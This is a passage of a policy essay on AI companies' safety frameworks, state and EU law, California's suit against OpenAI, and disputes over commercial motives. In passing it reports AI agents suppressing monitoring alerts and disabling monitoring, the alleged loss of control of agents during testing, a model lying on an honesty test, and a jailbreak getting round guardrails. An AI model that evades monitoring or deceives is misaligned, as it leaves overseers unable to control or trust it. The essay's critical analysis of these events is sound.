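OpenAI's reading makes some sense as engineering, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme. But it has two weaknesses as a defence. First, OpenAI admits that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy and used other benchmarks as a proxy. Second, its framework puts long-range autonomy among the Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level, so on this reading the safeguards depend on a threshold that OpenAI has never defined.

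The company also applied different standards of evidence to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it took a lack of evidence as enough reason not to treat the model as High in autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards.

In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. Later events have strengthened the case for them, regardless of what the framework required. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after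 the Hugging Face hack*).

### A numerical limit at xAI and a late model card at Google

xAI made a much more precise promise. Its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes on behalf of the Midas Project, objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

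This is the clearest breach of the group, unless the framework exempts coding models. It also shows that precise thresholds don't prevent every dispute. The model clearly exceeded the numerical limit, but xAI could still contest which models the limit covered.

Google promised to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had done additional safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already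 been running on this newer model. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and only left the public without the results for a week.

### What the scorecards measure

Two organisations grade developers on their overall safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, using criteria borrowed from industries that have managed danger for longer. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%.

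These grades are useful for comparing what companies have published, and two different methods produced the same leaders. They are much weaker evidence of whether companies keep their promises, because a grader who works from documents can confirm that a company has a rule on internal monitoring but not that the company follows it. Companies that disclose more also give graders more to credit and criticise. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause and OpenAI's first Critical rating, so neither reflects the policies and conduct of 2026.

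### What California requires

The disputes of 2026 differ from earlier ones because a developer that breaks its promises may now also be breaking the law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, outside assessments, the security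 of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

SB 53 leaves almost everything else to the company, including how capable a model must be to cross a threshold, how strong the safeguards must be and when development has to stop. A company may also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could probably have followed these steps to drop its pledge to pause without breaking the law, even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its framework under SB 53.

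Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI has also had a separate legal document since May 2026. A company with two documents can make ambitious promises in one and answer to the state only for the other. The alleged delay over Mythos Preview would breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it may have no consequences under SB 53.

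Another provision may reach further. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not those statements appear in the legal framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had misunderstood its own ambiguous wording might rely on that exception if accused of misleading the public. But the exception covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

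The state also gets some information that the public doesn't. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations.

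But the definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another heading, for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

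Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, which applies to each violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026, so $1 million was about half an hour's revenue. A finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more by damaging its reputation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged OpenAI violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company only has to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it.

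One argument for requiring so little, which Gallagher cites from the policy analyst Dean Ball, is that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have abandoned tests and thresholds, which supports his argument. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. Her model is American accounting, in which an expert non-profit writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. She argues that outside auditors alone wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it passed.

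### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the central duty on large developers, which is close to California's, as implementing, publishing and following a framework.

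The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that New York adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The most important remaining difference may be the regulator's powers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make rules as well as enforce them. The department could eventually fill in some of what the statute leaves to the companies, without waiting for the legislature.

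In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign it must satisfy the Act by other means. The code's safety and security chapter requires more than the American laws do, and it names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The inclusion of manipulation may explain why OpenAI covered it in the framework it wrote for legal compliance after removing persuasion from its own framework.

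| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer, subject to any state rules | The developer, for risks that include four named in the code |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
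| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

The code also requires signatories to forecast their models' progress. Signatories define tiers of risk, and where the tiers depend on capabilities, they must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they must explain their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

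Of the legal duties, the duty to estimate when a model will reach a capability threshold most closely reflects the argument for building safeguards in advance. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before reaching Critical capability, but it gave no date. A dated estimate would have let a regulator ask what safeguards OpenAI was building by then and how long they would take. However, the duty doesn't require a developer to build anything by the estimated date, and a developer can avoid being wrong by giving a wide enough range.

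### Federal policy in 2026

The federal government has no equivalent law. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a statute following the recommendation could remove California's duty without replacing it.

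In June the administration began to intervene in individual releases instead. An executive order called for a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

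The government can therefore use export controls to take a model off the market, a power SB 53 doesn't provide. But these controls don't depend on whether a developer has kept its promises, and a company can't prepare safeguards to meet the government's standard without having seen it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first big case over a developer's safeguards relies mainly on laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August 2026, and his office served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

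The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the breach.

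SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, while the older laws offer other remedies. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the case on LessWrong, lists an injunction, an order to fix the practices that created the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Vinyas also observes that earlier state suits against OpenAI mostly treated such incidents as deception of ChatGPT's users, whereas California presents the victims as the public and the owners of the systems that the agents attacked.

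If the court accepts the state's argument about deception, a developer could be liable for misleading assurances about its safeguards whether or not they appear in the framework it files under SB 53. That would make it riskier to put ambitious promises in a voluntary document and modest ones in the filed one, but it could also lead companies to promise less. A decision may take a long time, and a commenter on Vinyas's summary doubted the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which would bind OpenAI before a trial.

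## Whether the frameworks serve commercial or regulatory aims

Critics often say that AI companies' warnings of danger are good for business. They make at least five charges, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Outside tests have mostly rebutted the charge that the warnings are empty advertising. The critics have a stronger case that developers set thresholds they find tolerable, and that Anthropic has offered Congress weaker rules than its public statements suggested.

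| Charge | What to expect if it is true | What to expect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of danger advertise the product | Alarming claims that outside testers can't confirm, timed to help sales or fundraising | Claims that outside testers confirm, made even when they cost the company business |
| Frameworks turned into law burden smaller and open-weight rivals | Support for rules with high fixed costs and no exemptions | Support for exemptions and for rules that mostly slow the largest companies |
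| Companies offer self-regulation to forestall stricter law | Opposition to binding rules, or support for weak ones that block stronger ones | Support for binding rules that go beyond the company's own policy |
| Developers draw thresholds so that they can release their models | Definitions that loosen shortly before a model would cross them | Changes in both directions, and cautious ratings in doubtful cases |
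| Restricted access is a sales arrangement or saves computing power | Limits on the whole model that end when more computing power arrives | Limits on dangerous functions that end when safeguards are ready |

Some of these charges conflict. A company that exaggerated danger for publicity would rate its models as dangerous as it could, while one that wanted easy releases would play the danger down. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", as Futurism reports. He meant that they were trying to use regulation to control the industry and keep competitors out. In April 2026 he dismissed the drama over Mythos Preview as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. These two accusations are hard to combine, because a company that believes its own warnings, even if they are wrong, isn't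 inventing them to fool legislators.

Other critics accuse the same companies of seeking heavy regulation and of seeking light regulation. Both accusations could be true if the companies wanted a law that required enough paperwork to burden a small company but gave nobody the power to stop a large one from releasing a model.

### What a motive shows

A company can profit from a true warning. Insurers, for example, sell more policies after an accurate flood warning. A profit motive makes a warning less informative to the extent that the company would have given it whether or not it was true.

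Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. One developer would issue a warning for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If it issues a warning, the outsider should raise the estimate to 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26). A second developer has found that warnings increase sales, so it would issue one for 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. Its warning, even if it is correct, should raise the estimate only from 20% to 22% (0.18 ÷ 0.82).

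A developer's warning about its model is more credible when it goes against the developer's interests, because the developer then has less reason to issue it falsely. An outside test is better still, since it doesn't depend on the developer's word. Developers gain more directly from reassurance than from alarm, because they can sell a model they have rated safe. Their claim that a model is below a threshold therefore deserves less weight than their admission that it may be above one.

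People on both sides of this dispute also have interests in it, though that doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Gizmodo points out that David Sacks, the White House adviser who has pressed the charge of regulatory capture hardest, is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Sam Altman, who accuses Anthropic of marketing through fear, runs its main rival. On the other side, Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) notes that his venture firm has invested in it.

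In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson says he thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments. But he worries that every resulting change of policy "happens to be great for business", and that people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything. If he is right, Anthropic's sincerity doesn't stop it from believing whatever suits it.

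### Warnings as advertising

Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing after it announced Mythos Preview. He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to chosen customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also reports that he conceded some of the safety concerns were real. Within months, OpenAI issued a similar warning about Astra and limited its cyber functions to selected users.

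Outsiders have confirmed much of what both companies said. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed large jumps in cyber capability with both models. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security executive Alex Stamos, one of the independent specialists asked about Mythos Preview, called Anthropic's programme for defenders "a big deal, and really necessary". The reporter, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, sought outside opinions partly for that reason.

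Thompson sympathises with the cynics on one point. Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then in June sold the public a version with guardrails, called Fable. The American government restricted both models that month after learning of a way round the guardrails. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak demonstration had found only a few minor flaws that other public models could find too. The company stressed the danger when it was choosing the restrictions and played it down when the government chose them, although the statements don't contradict each other, because a model can be dangerous even if a particular jailbreak is trivial.

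The June restrictions hurt Anthropic commercially. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reports that the restrictions led potential customers, especially in Europe, to question whether they should rely on American models for anything essential, and that more American businesses were discussing open-source models. In *Open platforms beat power plays* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist formerly at Google Brain, argues that fear-based marketing makes such government action more likely. But Anthropic may not have foreseen this harm, so it is weak evidence of why the company gave the warning. Anthropic's two-month delay in putting Mythos on general sale is better evidence, because the company chose to delay.

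Some investors think the warnings are bad publicity for AI. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the warnings weren't the main cause of the public's distrust and that a cheerful marketing campaign wouldn't cure it. Amodei thought it fairer to criticise AI companies for not yet having delivered the benefits they promised.

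The timing of Anthropic's announcements doesn't settle whether its framework serves commercial aims. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May. It went public in November and announced its six-week delay less than two weeks later, when the shares rose. But a company that makes a safety announcement nearly every month will have made one shortly before any share sale. Anthropic also published its unflattering account of the unfiltered contractor chats in August, while it was preparing to go public. Companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to disclose their problems, so the disclosure doesn't prove good faith either.

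A public record of every warning a developer issues, including those not borne out, would settle the charge that the warnings serve commercial aims. Outside testers whom the developer can't veto would have to assess each one. If they confirmed most of a company's warnings, its next one would deserve attention even if it also helped sales.

### Laws that burden smaller rivals

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Similar wording soon appeared in a leaked draft presidential order, which *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reproduces. The draft called the catastrophic risks behind California's SB 53 "purely speculative". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses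 Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports a related complaint from November 2025 that companies were using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei responded at greater length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

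The exemption is good evidence against the charge as it applies to start-ups. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a law costs each covered company $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, would pay 0.03% of its revenue. A company just above the $500 million threshold would pay about 4%, and one below it would pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest for the few medium-sized companies that train very large models.

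Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier but doubts that this eliminates competition. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. Sacks replies with a concern more about delay than cost, predicting that a regulator would leave models waiting for approval while China's developers carried on.

Anthropic's response to an earlier bill is also evidence against the idea that it wants strict law to keep out competitors. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have placed heavier duties on large developers than SB 53 does. A company with that aim would have backed SB 1047 from the start, but Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken it and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill.

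The charge is stronger for open-weight models. thezvi observes that an open-weight model able to help novices make known weapons presumably can't meet the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry, because anyone can remove its safeguards. A law based on that standard could therefore ban a competitor's way of distributing models without naming the competitor. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their specific risks.

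Whether such a rule would be unfair depends on how dangerous unguarded models are. If they help people make weapons, the rule burdens open-weight developers because their product is riskier. LeCun accepts part of this principle. TechCentral.ie reports that, speaking in Paris about the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, he said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". He and Anthropic disagree about when the knowledge a model spreads becomes dangerous.

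Anthropic's clearest move against competitors came when it launched Fable 5 and secretly made the model less effective for people building advanced language models. In the system card, which Thompson quotes, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who lacked comparable safeguards. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, AI researchers saw the hidden downgrade as an attempt to hamper open-source work, and Anthropic apologised. It now tells users when it passes such a request to an older model.

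Ng compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software. He thought Anthropic had used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. The safety argument has some basis, because faster AI progress leaves everyone less time to build safeguards. But Anthropic still used its models to speed up its own research. If weak safeguards at other companies were the real concern, a rival with safeguards as good as Anthropic's should have been able to get an exemption.

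An outside auditor could test this by offering Anthropic such a rival, or by checking whose requests the company blocks. For the laws, a regulator could publish how much companies of different sizes spend on compliance. If the cost were trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, that would answer most of Sacks's charge, though not his objection to delay.

### Self-regulation in place of stricter law

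Other critics fear that the companies will face too little regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns against weak federal rules, written by industry, that would stop states from passing stricter ones. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* makes a similar complaint about an Illinois bill under which developers would agree to publish safety reports, calling OpenAI's part in it "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability".

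Simeon Campos, who has worked on European and international AI standards, made an early version of the argument in October 2023. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023), he predicted that companies would push a misleading version of these policies on governments, and that legislators would accept it because it seemed to require no trade-off between safety and progress. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and publish alongside them the rules they thought would be sufficient.

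Paul Christiano agreed in the opening lines of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that such policies were no substitute for law. Anthropic eventually did something close to what Campos had asked when it began publishing recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of American state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Company policies setting a ceiling on legislation would explain this pattern, but it could also have arisen because legislators could only find the votes for duties that companies already accepted. In the second case, the frameworks may have allowed some laws to pass where none would have otherwise.

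Anthropic's public positions mostly count against the charge that it is trying to prevent binding law. It opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, and it supported SB 53. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compares this with the $125 million that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend on supporters of lighter regulation. A company trying to prevent binding law would have given to the rival group. The donation doesn't show whether Anthropic wants law in order to burden its competitors, because it would make sense either way.

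In June Amodei published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, along with an essay arguing that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. The proposal would require developers to test their models, publish summaries and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which was more than any American law required. According to Quartz (2026), repeated violations would bring rising penalties tied to worldwide revenue.

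### The bill that Anthropic gave to Congress

A leak in October 2026 made it possible to compare these public statements with what Anthropic was offering privately. The company had shared a confidential draft of a federal law with a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would work roughly like this:

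1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind has 72 hours to report it to the department.
3. To block a model, the department must persuade a federal court that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
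4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and considers the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft would not override child-safety or civil-rights laws.

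Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, which would give them a reason to compete by offering the least troublesome checks. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

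Hashim also found improvements over the FRONTIER Act in the sections on security, containment failures and automated AI research. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the House's draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

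Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly to the criticism. He said that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in return for a very strong national standard, and he promised to rewrite wording that was "not precise enough". He said the draft's thresholds came from California law and probably needed to be reconsidered. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is large and open to abuse, but he didn't want a standard of proof so high that the government could never use that power.

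Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, rejects most of this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He takes the danger of government abuse seriously, but he thinks officials must be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone. An evaluator chosen by the developer would also probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

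The draft fits badly with the argument behind Anthropic's own framework. Cimino said the aim was to let a court block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, which is the if-then rule. But under the draft, the government would have to prove that a large harm is imminent. The Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, would probably not have qualified. By the time a harm is imminent, it may also be too late to build the missing safeguards.

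Anthropic may have been trying to protect itself from the government more than from safety rules. The Commerce Department had given it no details of the concern behind the June restrictions. Hashim accepts this explanation but still concludes that the company's business interests prevailed. In December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he hadn't read the document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he acknowledged mistakes in the process.

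His account makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't make the text stronger. The draft would have created a new national duty to use outside evaluators in exchange for removing powers that states already have. On balance, it supports a moderate version of the charge, that Anthropic wants binding rules but prefers ones that give officials little power over it.

Developers could help settle whether the frameworks serve commercial or regulatory aims by publishing every draft and amendment they give to legislators. Anthropic's revised text will be informative, as will its position on the FRONTIER Act if the bill comes to a vote without the changes the company wants.

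### Thresholds that allow release

Campos objected that frameworks define dangerous capabilities without defining how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called it "unlikely" that a certain kind of model could survive on its own outside the company. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that nobody could hold the company to it. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

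He also objected to the exception for careless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that the clause "kills commitments" because every company considers itself careful. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

thezvi makes a similar complaint about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which relies on "strong arguments" that risks are under control. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he writes, and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He admits that the obvious alternative, a government veto over releases, has dangers of its own.

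Numerical risk limits would help less than Campos hoped. Anthropic later estimated the risk from novel biological weapons at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. That range is too wide to show whether the company would have kept a promise to stay below 1 in 1,000. With such a limit, though, Anthropic would still have had to explain why it went ahead without knowing whether it met the limit.

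Some changes look convenient for Anthropic. It made the warning line in one of its virology trials harder to reach, and in July 2026 it narrowed its threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped cyber operations on the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cyberattacks, internally. thezvi wonders whether the company removed the category because its models would pass every test.

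If Anthropic did this in order to release Mythos Preview freely, it still kept the model off general sale, although its policy had never had a cyber threshold that required this. OpenAI rated Astra Critical when it could have defended a lower rating, and Google added earlier thresholds and stronger security in April 2026. Developers evidently don't always choose the interpretation that is easiest for them.

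Campos doubted that companies would strengthen weak first versions over time, and the record since 2023 is mixed. An outside body could check whether frameworks are getting weaker by grading each new model under both the current framework and the previous one, and publishing any difference. If models repeatedly crossed the old thresholds but not the new ones, that would be strong evidence of weakening. Campos also proposed that a panel of forecasters and risk experts without ties to the company estimate the yearly chance that a given model is stolen and then used to cause a catastrophe.

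### Restricted access as a business decision

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the analyst Ben Pouladian argued that the company was limiting access mainly because it lacked the hardware to serve everyone. In *The Compute Confession* (2026), he describes a model that Anthropic "cannot afford to run". Thompson predicts a different commercial use of safety, in which Anthropic restricts direct access to its models and steers customers towards its own products, where it can keep them more easily.

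Pouladian's explanation doesn't work for Astra, because OpenAI sold the model to the public and withheld only its advanced cyber functions, which saves little computing power. Astra's safeguards also annoy paying customers. According to Axios, when the monitor wrongly flags a customer's task running through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

The evidence on Mythos Preview is less clear because Anthropic withheld the whole model. Two months later it released a version with extra safeguards, as one would expect if it had been waiting for those safeguards. But in two months a company could also add computing power or make a model cheaper to run. Both safety concerns and a hardware shortage may have delayed the release, since a company without enough hardware to offer a model widely loses little by holding it back for safety.

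Anthropic's choice of partners is equally ambiguous. The first group included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, all attractive customers. It also included the Linux Foundation, which makes sense if the purpose was to repair important code, because the foundation supports free software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic left out OpenAI at first, which Fortune took as a possible sign of the distrust between the two companies.

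Anthropic could answer most of these questions by publishing what the partners paid, how it chose them, whom it turned down and how much computing power it had available in April. Another test is its rule that all Fable 5 data must be kept for 30 days. The company says it needs the data to detect jailbreaks and won't use it for training, but Thompson expects it to change its mind because the data is so valuable. If an independent organisation stored the data and released it only for security investigations, Anthropic could keep the safety benefit without being able to train on the data.
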